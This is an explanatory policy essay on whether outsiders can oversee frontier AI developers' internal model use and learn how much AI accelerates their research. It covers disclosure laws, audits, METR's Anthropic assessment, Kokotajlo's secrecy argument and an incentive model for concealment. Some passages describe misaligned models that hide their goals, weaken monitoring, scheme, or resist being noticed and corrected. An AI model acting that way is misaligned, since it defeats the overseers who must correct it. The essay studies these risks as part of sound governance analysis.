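# Can Oversight of Internal AI Use Work When Developers Gain from Hiding Acceleration?

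## Internal use of AI models and what outsiders can see of it

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. These frontier developers sell access to their models and also use the same models, or stronger ones, inside the company to write software, analyze experiments and help build their successors. Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it to the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal deployment, in which a model performs tasks and produces value for its developer, from development, in which the model is still being built.

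Months can pass between first internal use and release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, collects the few cases on public record. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to customers. The company also finished Voice Engine, a speech generation system, in late 2022 and kept it from the public for more than a year. More recently, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* listed three unreleased Anthropic models whose training had ended between July and October 2026. A long gap does not prove secrecy. Stix and colleagues commend OpenAI's caution with Voice Engine because the company used the time for safety research.

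Staff often work with a less restricted version than customers do. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request because the developer has left out the training to refuse harmful ones. An internal model may also read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Some of its users are not people: one AI agent (a program that carries out tasks of many steps on its own) can call up other agents and hand them work. Internal users get more computing power as well. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom the newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes, put the factor at something like 10,000, which is a guess and not a measurement. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.)

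Outsiders learn how common these practices are mostly from the companies. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues found no public evidence about internal systems' permissions, and they called their own account speculative. Nine months later, Kwon and Casper wrote with more confidence, but they relied partly on executives' remarks, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's claim that the company's model Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

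A safety test just before public release comes too late to address the risks that arise while a model is still internal. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by the Berkeley nonprofit METR, explains why such tests suit products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer, better than they suit powerful AI models. Before release, thieves can steal a model, an employee can misuse it, and a model with the wrong goals could sabotage research even during its own training.

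### Acceleration and labor uplift

Acceleration is how many times faster a company makes AI progress than it did before AI contributed much to the research. If progress that used to take the company two years now takes one, its acceleration is 2.

Acceleration is easy to miscalculate, as an example from Stix and colleagues shows. They assume that algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer can get from a given amount of computing power, normally improves threefold each year. If an AI system tripled this rate, to ninefold a year, efficiency would grow by a factor of 9^*t* after *t* years, because the gains compound. The company would reach the old yearly gain when 9^*t* = 3, which gives *t* = ½. It would do a year's work in six months, so its acceleration would be 2, even though its yearly gain had tripled. One person could honestly describe this company as "three times as fast" and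 another as "twice as fast". In general, acceleration on such a measure is the logarithm of the new yearly factor divided by the logarithm of the old one.

Labor uplift is how much more work a researcher gets done with AI help. It is larger than the acceleration it produces, because a research company needs more than labor. Take an engineer who spends half the day writing code and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and reading results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the old day's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 0.56 of a day, and the engineer gets roughly 1.8 times as much done. Even instant coding would only double the output. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, similarly argues that a large rise in code per engineer at Anthropic means a much smaller rise in research, because other work becomes the bottleneck. Some of each researcher's gain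 is also lost at the company level, because researchers share a limited number of machines for experiments, and people who have ideas twice as fast may wait longer for their turn.

These quantities differed widely at Anthropic in 2026. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to The Indian Express, staff who used the company's strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR used internal data to estimate an acceleration of about twofold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR gave the staff polls very little weight because people had answered them with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the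 same as the company's.

A developer can quote its code output to look fast or, if it wants to look slow, correctly dismiss the same number as a poor measure of acceleration. Anyone who has to prepare for the next model needs to know the acceleration itself, because it determines how soon that model arrives.

### Who knows what

Once a developer releases a model, customers complain about it, academics test it, journalists write about its failures and rivals compare it with their own. Internal use gives outsiders no such signals. Kwon and Casper conclude that outsiders learn about it only when the company chooses to disclose it.

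Research staff have the most direct knowledge of how a developer uses its models. They see the training runs, and they know which tasks they have stopped doing themselves. But each of them sees only part of the work, and their impressions of the whole are unreliable. Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, a periodic account of its models' dangers and its safeguards. METR (2026) judged that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

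Executives can ask for the test scores of every unreleased model and for the computing budget, and compare them with earlier years, but they still may not arrive at a single number for how much AI is speeding up research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". This matters for oversight because management can choose the low end of a range of honest estimates and still believe, or at least claim, that it has told the truth.

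The board of directors depends on what executives tell it. It may not even have access to the newest model. Stix and colleagues note that a company could restrict a system so that the chief executive and senior managers can use it but the board cannot.

Outside assessors see what the company agrees to show them, which can be a great deal. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's published report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. That reason may well be sound, but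 a company with something to hide could give the same one, and a reader of the redacted text cannot tell which is the case.

Regulators receive less, and where the law requires disclosure at all, they mostly get summaries that the company writes. Kwon and Casper point out that an agency needs information to know what to ask for, but can get that information only by asking. They contrast this with US nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

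The public is last in the chain and relies on published reports and the news. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 allows a rare comparison of the public and internal views, because METR read the public text, a private version and other internal data. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The understatement need not have been deliberate, but it means that a careful outsider with only the public report would have underestimated the acceleration.

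Management is involved in nearly every step of this chain. It briefs the board, negotiates the assessor's contract, and approves what goes to the regulator and the press. The clearest exception is when an employee contacts an outsider directly.

### What Apollo Research proposed

Stix and colleagues wrote the first detailed plan for governing internal deployment, with two dangers in mind. The first is loss of control. A company might unknowingly use a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, to do AI research. If the model conceals its goals, it could weaken the company's monitoring or pass those goals on to the next model, and each round of faster research would leave people less time to catch it. The second danger is a concentration of power that nobody outside the company detects. Rapid progress through better software requires no new data centers,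 so outsiders may not see it happening. A company, or a few of its leaders, could then have capabilities that rival a state's before any government knew.

The plan combines several defenses against these dangers, on the theory that one will catch what another misses. The company would extend its existing safety policy to internal use and test each model for hidden aims and other dangerous capabilities before staff use it. An internal usage policy would specify which employees and AI systems may use the model and for what, with access narrowing as models grow more capable. An Internal Deployment Team of employees would run the tests, enforce the limits and write a technical report for an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would decide whether the company may use the model internally at all. The board could inspect usage, order audits and call in outside experts. Its members would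 be independent specialists whom the company appoints or, for models that bear on national security, government officials.

The board would also ensure that selected government agencies receive a description of each model's capabilities before internal use begins, the usage policy and, where national security is at stake, the test results. The public would get only an outline of the arrangements, since Stix and colleagues fear that more detail would fuel a race between companies. For problems these measures miss, they suggest emergency plans drawn up with governments and an anonymous reporting channel for employees, which an independent third party would run under rules against retaliation. They argue that companies might accept all this in return for benefits that governments can provide, such as energy supplies, faster permits and protection against spies.

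This design is better suited to a careless company than to one reluctant to disclose. The board first learns of a problem from a report by employees, and in the basic version the company chooses the board. Stix and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They cite OpenAI's former board as evidence that an outside board can fail, because much depends on who can overrule or dissolve it, and they warn against relying on whistleblowers alone. The information they would send to governments also includes no figure for acceleration. An agency that received a dated description of every internal model could make a rough estimate by comparing each model with its predecessors, but only if the company left none out and described them all on the same scale.

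### When a channel works

News of acceleration might reach people outside a company's management through several channels: usage policies, boards, reports to governments, outside assessors and employees who speak up. A channel works if it brings materially true information about acceleration to someone who can act on it, in time, even when management would rather it did not.

A report can contain no false statements and still not be "materially true". For example, a company would mislead its reader if its honest estimates of acceleration ran from 1.3 to 3 and it reported only 1.3. The recipient must also have some power to respond, like a board that can stop a deployment or an agency that can demand safeguards. A newspaper reader has little such power, even if well informed. Reports must also arrive sooner as acceleration grows. At an acceleration of 2, a report that arrives three months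 late is behind by six months of progress at the old pace, and at 4 it is behind by a year.

The condition about management's wishes is the hardest to test, because the best-documented case so far does not meet it. Anthropic invited METR in and supplied the data, and the public learned something the company's own August report had not conveyed. This is evidence of what assessors can find out at a willing company, even one that then withholds most of the supporting detail, but not of what anyone would have learned if Anthropic had wanted to keep the figure private.

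## The main views on whether this oversight can work

Most disagreement about overseeing internal deployment concerns how far outsiders can rely on the company. Some would require developers to disclose what they are doing and would penalize false statements. Others would give a company's account little weight until outsiders with inside access had checked it. More pessimistic writers expect that arrangements requiring the company's consent will fail when AI is most dangerous. Some people, at the companies and elsewhere, think developers are right to keep some of their knowledge to themselves.

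### Required disclosure

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. The same month he asked senior figures from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to report on how the state should govern advanced AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, gave the group's answer the following June. They describe their approach as "trust but verify", and they neither support nor oppose any particular bill. Applied to internal deployment, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

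1. Developers know much more about their models than governments or the public do, and the industry has no settled norms about what to publish.
2. Transparency therefore has to begin with a duty to publish, to standards that policymakers set.
3. Good rules also give companies reasons to cooperate, for instance by recognizing those with the best safety practices.
4. Protection for whistleblowers and safe harbors for outside evaluators bring out information that companies leave out of their own reports.
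5. Early choices shape later ones, so it is worth starting before the technology and the habits around it have settled.

Anthropic has also proposed a federal law. A company that asks to be regulated may want mild rules in place of strict ones, but it may also want its competitors to carry a burden it already carries.

A legal duty to disclose has two advantages over a promise. It applies to rivals too, so an honest company does not give away information that a less honest one keeps. It also gives employees something definite to report. An engineer who thinks management is playing down the role of AI in research has little basis for a complaint if the company never published anything on the subject. The complaint is much stronger if an executive has signed a statement to a regulator that the engineer knows is false, and a penalty for false statements gives the executive a reason to worry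 about such a complaint.

Supporters of disclosure can also point out that openness sometimes benefits the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list what a developer might gain from letting outsiders examine its safety practices. The examination can catch a problem before it causes a costly incident. It can also win over businesses and government agencies that hesitate to buy AI, help the developer stand out when it bids for contracts, and provide evidence of reasonable care if someone later sues. Insurers, some of which now exclude AI harms altogether, might offer coverage once they had reliable data on the risks.

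These benefits are real, but they reward a company for showing that its products are safe, and it is less clear that they reward it for reporting acceleration. A hospital that buys a model cares whether the model makes things up, but may not care how quickly the developer is building the next one.

The California proposals have a similar gap. Bommasani and colleagues find too little public information about data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before deployment, and effects on society after it. They also recommend a system for reporting harmful events, which would monitor models already in use. A state could adopt all of this and still learn nothing about how much AI is speeding up research. But adding a line about acceleration to a disclosure law would be easy enough, and Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to be able to revise both the thresholds that trigger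 a duty and the measures behind them. Someone who holds this view can reasonably answer that extending an incomplete law is easier than passing a new one.

### Checks by outsiders with inside access

Brundage and colleagues think that public disclosure is not enough on its own, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and most readers could not interpret them. They also doubt that companies will judge themselves fairly. A developer deciding whether its models are too risky to use is also trying to improve them quickly and stay ahead of competitors, and its safety team may come under pressure to narrow a test or approve a model early. Careful companies also face a market disadvantage, because careless ones can make the same claims in their reports while spending much less on safety.

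One proposed remedy is frontier AI auditing, in which independent experts use deep access to non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with the relevant standards. The auditors could examine the training process, the allocation of computing power and the minutes of safety decisions, and interview staff. Their audits would include internal deployment. They would reassess the company as its systems changed, because a finding can go out of date within days or weeks.

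Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels according to how much the auditor must take on trust. Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors at this low end of the scale rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess a particular system. At level 2 they see more non-public material, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole organization. They can rule out important deception by the company only at level 4. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

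Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that today's audits offer decent protection against a company that is mistaken about its own risks, but much less against one that is lying. They call for research and trial audits to make higher levels of assurance possible. For now, no audit can settle whether a company that gains from concealment is hiding something.

Apollo Research wants outside checks to cover how a model was trained. Its earlier plan for internal deployment relied mostly on employees and a company board, but it has since proposed "training-run assessments". In these, a third party studies how a model developed during the later stages of training by examining intermediate versions, the tasks and rewards the developer used, and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model is not enough to find scheming, in which an AI pursues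 hidden aims. It wants developers to let third parties do these assessments or verify the developers' own claims. It intends to offer the service itself, so it has some interest in the proposal being adopted.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, has concentrated on whether companies keep their promises. It describes work on compliance reviews, in which an independent party would check whether a developer had followed its published safety framework. Such a review could reveal that a company had crossed one of its own thresholds and carried on as before. It would be of little use if the framework had no threshold for acceleration, or had one too vague for a reviewer to tell whether the company had crossed it.

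Outsiders who test models today often work under much worse conditions than any of these proposals assume. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. A company could easily satisfy such a rule while revealing very little.

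None of these proposals is mainly meant to measure acceleration. Brundage and colleagues organize their audits around misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction. Acceleration affects all four but is not a category of its own. METR did set out to measure it, and found that access solves only part of the problem. After Anthropic redacted METR's report of about 100 pages, METR said that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal", ETV Bharat reported. The contract did let METR disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

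This camp overlaps with the supporters of disclosure. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, is also an author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, as are Charlotte Stix and Matteo Pistillo, who wrote Apollo's earlier plan. According to the paper, its authors do not all endorse every claim in it. The California report also recommends outside evaluation. The two camps differ on how much to trust a company's report before outsiders have checked it. On the California view, the report is useful from the day a law requires it, while supporters of auditing consider it an unverified claim until that check is done.

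It is also unclear why a company with something to hide would agree to an audit. Brundage and colleagues mostly want to make audits attractive through government purchasing rules, insurance and safe harbors for auditors. These incentives may work for a company that needs customers and a good reputation.

### When the company has most to hide

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks a developer may stop caring about such incentives at the worst possible time. He sets out the argument in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. It has six main steps:

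1. A company may well train AGI before the end of the decade. By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.
2. The company's leaders will want to keep it secret while they use it to build even more powerful systems. They will be afraid of a public backlash, of competitors racing harder, and of someone shutting them down.
3. They will probably succeed for some months, since a company whose AI does the research needs to let fewer people in on the secret.
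4. So a few dozen people will have to find out whether the latest AI is trustworthy, and an equally small group will decide which of their concerns to take seriously.
5. Hurried and largely automated development will lead to at least a few failures in which an AI tries to stop people from noticing or fixing what is wrong with it. Once AI is broadly more capable than humans, one such failure could be catastrophic.
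6. Even if the AI does what its makers want, those few people will have unprecedented power over everyone else.

When Kokotajlo wrote this, he guessed that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before its developer announced it. He predicted that leaders would try to lengthen that gap once AI could automate their research. Step 3 is the most open to factual dispute, and he says he would be glad to be wrong about it, for example because the training turned out to require millions of interactions with customers. Someone could doubt that step and still accept the rest as a reason to prepare, because being unprepared would be so harmful.

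Kokotajlo's account of the government's role raises a particular problem for plans that rely on reports to officials. He expects the company to tell the president early, ask for help with security and warn of the danger from China. An employee who later went public would then look like a traitor rather than a whistleblower. The White House would also hesitate to consult many outside scientists, because each one might leak. In this scenario the company reports to the government on time, and perhaps accurately, but the number of people who can challenge its decisions barely grows.

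He compares this with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. He expects something similar with AGI, which Chinese intelligence would probably find out about while the American public would not.

Kokotajlo recommends milder measures than a ban or government inspectors, and he says he is less sure of these recommendations than of his argument. Chief executives would promise in public not to train AGI in secret. Companies would then make commitments, and governments would issue regulations or executive orders, so that no one could break that promise unnoticed. For instance, once a model reached certain test scores, its developer would publish the best internal results on every important measure of capability. At least 10,000 outside researchers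 would be able to use every model still in use inside the company, under heavy monitoring. The company would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it does not think it is endangering the public, and its employees could criticize the document online without asking permission.

A weakness of this plan, on Kokotajlo's own premises, is that the company must make the promise while it is still willing to, then keep it after gaining strong reasons to break it. One reader who replied to the essay also worried that an AI with hidden aims could help its makers find ways out of earlier commitments to openness. Kokotajlo would presumably answer that 10,000 people will notice if a company breaks its promise and cuts off their access to its models, whereas nobody notices when a company fails to publish a report it never agreed to write. But the company could still appear to keep its promise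 by giving them everything except the newest model.

Another objection in the replies to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* is that publicity would not spread power very far. The commenter argued that whoever chooses a superhuman AI's goals holds the power, whether or not the public is watching, and that if the developers tell the president, he may take over. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats information as the goal. Kokotajlo makes the more limited claim that publicity would lead more people to examine the models and the safety case, and would make it harder for a small group to seize control.

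Others have called for the government to compel evidence. After METR published its redacted report in November 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, endorsed the idea and wanted members of Congress to see the unredacted report. He also praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. He would have liked fewer redactions, but accepted them if they were necessary to get any report at all.

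Unlike everything in Kokotajlo's plan, a subpoena does not depend on an earlier promise. It is also a single demand for evidence and sets no rule about what the company may do next. Mowshowitz's position implies a useful arrangement in which the company cooperates with an assessor in return for redactions and Congress subpoenas the redacted material. The risk is that the next company sees this happen and decides not to invite an assessor.

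In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent legal demands for information to Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands do not appear to concern acceleration, but they show that an agency can require documents from these companies when it has a legal reason to ask.

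The most demanding conclusion one could draw from Kokotajlo's premises is that governments should limit AI development itself. If no channel can be trusted once AI is doing most of the research, the safe course is to stop a company from reaching that point until someone can check what it is doing. Kokotajlo writes that a serious slowdown would require international coordination, but his essay recommends transparency and does not propose a limit on development. A call for a subpoena is not a call for such a limit either. To justify a limit on the grounds that a company might hide acceleration, one must also assume that undetected acceleration would do more harm than delaying useful AI.

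### The case for keeping some things secret

McCandlish is Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, answerable for its main safety policy. His defense of the company's redactions rests on the same concern that led METR to investigate. He agrees that the speed of AI progress determines how quickly the risks grow, so his point that the details would help others go faster is about safety as well as commerce. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and calls the decision a tradeoff. He thinks Anthropic chose correctly but says the company is still weighing the pros and cons.

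By this argument, outsiders need to know how fast a company is going so they can prepare for the next model, but rivals would benefit more from knowing why it is going that fast. Anthropic's decision to let METR publish its estimate of a twofold speedup, with much of the evidence about causes removed, was therefore close to ideal. The argument does not justify hiding the estimate itself.

In practice, it is hard to show how much a developer's research has sped up without revealing how the developer did it. METR said that redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of acceleration. An estimate is only as convincing as the reasons behind it, and some of those reasons describe what the company did. If a developer had found a way to let AI agents run experiments without supervision, an assessor could report that research was going twice as fast, but it might have to mention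 the agents to explain why the speedup was 2x rather than 1.3x.

The idea that openness should decrease as AI becomes more powerful is an old one at these companies. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an early version of it in a message quoted in Willison (2024). He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and progress suddenly becomes very fast, open publication would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. It would therefore make sense to be less open as AI got closer, he argued, but sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. The message shows that the safety argument for secrecy came before the present commercial race, but also that a company's view of openness can depend on what it needs at the time.

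Kokotajlo once held a related view, that openness would set off a race which someone would win by neglecting safety. He changed his mind partly because he came to believe that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China would learn the important facts through spying. He also decided that he had oversimplified the choice, because there are many options between releasing a model for anyone to copy and telling nobody that it exists. He favors one in which the public knows what the latest systems can do but terrorists cannot get hold of them. He had also trusted well-meaning people to use AGI well if they built it first, but he now thinks that even they would be tempted to abuse their power.

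A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* thought the point about China was irrelevant. The commenter argued that American companies probably do not spy on one another as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they may learn a good deal only from disclosure. Internal test results would help them choose research directions and persuade investors to fund the work. Access to the models would allow distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on how large the resulting speedup would be.

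Nobody in the exchange offered real figures, but invented ones can illustrate what is at stake. Suppose a rival needs 12 months of progress at the old pace to match the leader's best internal model, and its own acceleration is 1.25. It will catch up in 9.6 months. If the leader's disclosures raised the rival's acceleration to 1.5, it would catch up in 8 months, about seven weeks sooner. If they raised it to 2, it would catch up in 6 months, more than three and a half months sooner. Letting governments and thousands of scientists know what is coming may justify losing seven weeks. Losing three and a half months is harder to justify, particularly if the rival is the more careless of the two.

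Someone replied to that comment by asking what a rule for every company would do, rather than what one company would choose. No developer wants to help its competitors, but under a common rule each would both give and receive information. The important question is then whether a leader with a comfortable advantage would really spend more on safety than one in a close race. The same writer suspected that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is going on. If so, rivals would learn little from disclosure, while everyone else would gain a credible source for claims that they can now dismiss as hype.

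The commenter who raised the objection replied with further doubts. Information might flow from careful companies to reckless ones. More sharing could speed up the whole field, or slow it down by making secret discoveries less valuable to investors. The commenter also saw a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would reduce overall spending on safety. The commenter did not consider these points very strong and remained sympathetic to the idea that transparency would probably raise spending on safety.

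Almost everyone in this debate accepts some secrecy. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish redacted audit reports as long as the board, the executives and in some cases regulators received the full text. Apollo Research has a rule of showing sensitive information to as few people as is practical, on the grounds that its own findings could be dangerous in the wrong hands. But neither would let the company alone decide what to remove and who may see the full text. McCandlish's argument is a reason to keep the details from competitors. It applies to regulators only if one doubts that any of them can keep a secret.

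### Where the views part

Much of the dispute is about whether developers gain from concealment. The benefits of oversight that Brundage and colleagues list come mostly from customers, insurers and courts, and they matter to a company that depends on selling its models. Kokotajlo describes a company that has begun to care more about what its best model can discover than about what customers will pay for it. Both could be right about the same company at different times. Mowshowitz gives a reason to doubt that developers are hiding much at present. He was surprised that METR's findings surprised anyone, since people with inside information had been "shouting from the rooftops" that progress was fast. But a general warning commits a company to very little, and a company can give one while keeping the figures to itself.

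The views also depend to different degrees on whether anyone can measure acceleration. Penalties for false reports depend on it heavily, because a prosecutor has to show that a number was wrong and not merely low. Auditors also need it to verify a company's figure. Mowshowitz reports that METR had very good access and still put the increase in the rate of progress anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Kokotajlo's proposals would be less affected than the others if measurement failed, because outsiders who can use the internal models and see their test scores do not have to agree on an acceleration figure. McCandlish's position depends on measurement more than it appears to. It assumes that a company can give the public a trustworthy figure for its speed while keeping the explanation private, which is difficult if the speed is uncertain and experts disagree about how to read the evidence.

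The channels of oversight differ in what they can get from an unwilling management. A disclosure law can require a signed statement. An auditor can learn whatever the company's systems and staff reveal, within the limits that Brundage and colleagues admit. Congress can demand documents, but it can't obtain an acceleration figure that the company never calculated. Employees may know things that auditors and Congress wouldn't think to look for.

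If every channel is weak, supporters of oversight have to hope that several together are strong. Bommasani and colleagues call their principles a package, and Apollo's original plan relied on one defense catching what another missed. Combining channels works when they fail for different reasons. Kokotajlo's scenario is troubling because they would all fail for the same reason. If management lets only a few dozen people know what the newest model can do, that single decision keeps the facts from most of the staff, from an assessor who does not know the model exists, and from any board member management chooses not to tell.

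## Do developers gain more from hiding acceleration or from announcing it?

In 2026 the leading developers often publicized that their research was speeding up, whereas Kokotajlo's scenario assumes that a developer in that position will want to keep quiet about it. Anthropic and OpenAI both published evidence that AI was doing more of their research, and Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might soon cross its own threshold for acceleration. Whether a company has more reason to hide acceleration or to advertise it depends on who is listening and how far ahead the company is.

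### What a company gains by hiding

A developer that hides its acceleration may stay ahead for longer, and Anthropic evidently puts a high value on staying ahead. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the form a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he takes to mean recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. But rivals benefit more from knowing the causes of a speedup than from knowing its size, as McCandlish's defense of the redactions assumes. Protecting a lead is therefore a strong reason to hide the causes of acceleration and a weaker reason to hide the rate, though the rate alone could persuade a rival that handing more research to AI was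 worth the money.

A company that has promised stricter security once acceleration passes a threshold can also postpone the expense and delay by reporting a lower figure. The temptation is greatest near the threshold, where honest estimates may fall on both sides.

Public evidence of rapid acceleration might also lead to new regulation. In the United States this risk was probably modest in late 2026, since the Trump administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves, as ETV Bharat reported. A company that expects no new law whatever it reveals gains little by hiding information from lawmakers. But the risk could rise quickly after an accident or an election, and a company cannot make a published figure secret again.

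Governments might also respond more directly. A developer that announces a large lead tells foreign spies whose models are most worth stealing, and it may give its own government a reason to take the company over. Staying silent protects the developer less than it seems to. Kokotajlo expects Chinese intelligence to find out anyway and the company to tell the president itself. If he is right, silence would mostly keep the information from the public.

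### What it gains by announcing

Investors are the audience most likely to reward a company for acceleration, and Anthropic needs a great deal of their money. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The company offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees and expenses (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) mentions reports that the offering could value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Evidence that Claude is helping to build a better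 Claude could easily persuade investors that the company is worth 1% more, which would add $15 billion to $20 billion to its value.

Announcing acceleration may also attract staff and customers. Sutskever saw long ago that openness helped OpenAI recruit, and researchers today may prefer to work where they can use the strongest internal models. A business that is about to commit its software to one developer's models for several years has more reason than most buyers to care how fast those models improve.

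Announcing acceleration can also help a company influence policy. While METR was assessing Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. His warning is more convincing if his company can show the speedup he is worried about. Anthropic also benefits commercially if officials believe the warning. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that the company will not slow down alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

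A developer can gain all these benefits from a high figure, whether or not it is accurate. A developer that is raising money has an incentive to exaggerate, so its announcement of rapid acceleration could be hype. The main check is its legal duties to investors, which can make both exaggeration and silence expensive.

### Different figures for different audiences

A company does not have to give everyone the same impression, and it can vary the impression without lying. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how many figures can describe the same speedup. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its Anthropic report, and she gives her own opinions. She starts from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are improving about twice as fast as before:

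1. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than it used to, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives them equal weight, output is proportional to the square root of labor multiplied by the square root of computing power. To double output with the same machines a company needs 4 times the labor, and to triple it, 9 times.
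3. Discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones, so labor uplift must keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that it is around 10.

A company in this position could tell investors that AI makes its researchers ten times as productive and tell a regulator that progress has only doubled. Both statements would be defensible, though Cotra stresses that her figures are very uncertain.

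Anthropic's conduct in 2026 roughly fits this pattern. It presented AI-driven research to investors as central to its business. It removed the causes of the speedup from METR's report, which kept rivals from learning them. Its risk reports, which the public and officials read, were more modest. METR found that the argument in the February report did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration, and it later judged that the August report understated the acceleration under way. These differences could be innocent, since different teams write these documents for different purposes and the pace may have picked up between documents. But deliberately adjusting the message to each audience would produce much the same record.

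Publishing a document limits this sort of tailoring. Rivals, officials and journalists can read an S-1 and compare it with the company's risk report. They usually cannot read what a private company tells its investors.

### When concealment pays

The incentives on both sides fit into a simple condition. Concealment pays when

G > p × L

where G is the gain from concealment, p is the chance of exposure and L is the loss if exposed. G is a net figure, so one must subtract whatever the company gives up by not announcing. The condition also assumes that the company keeps G even if someone exposes it later. If exposure would wipe out the gain as well, concealment pays only when (1 − *p*) × G > *p* × L, which is harder to satisfy.

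The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer is level with its only rival when AI raises the developer's acceleration to 2, while the rival's stays at 1. If the developer announces the speedup, the rival copies its methods and stays level. If the developer hides it, its lead grows each month by one month of progress at the old pace, reaching 12 months after a year. If each month of lead is worth $500 million, that lead is worth $6 billion. Hiding also saves $3 billion a year by avoiding safeguards and regulation, but it costs $4 billion a year in investment, recruits and customers that an announcement would have brought in. G is therefore $6 billion plus $3 billion minus $4 billion, or $5 billion.

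If hiding gains the company $5 billion and exposure would cost it $20 billion, the break-even chance of exposure is 5/20, or 25%. The company does better to be honest if the chance is 30%, because the expected loss is $6 billion, but it does better to hide if the chance is 20%, because the expected loss falls to $4 billion.

The result changes if the lead compounds. Suppose each new model speeds up research further, so acceleration is 2 in the first six months, 3 in the next six, then 4, then 5. The rival stays at 1, and the other figures do not change.

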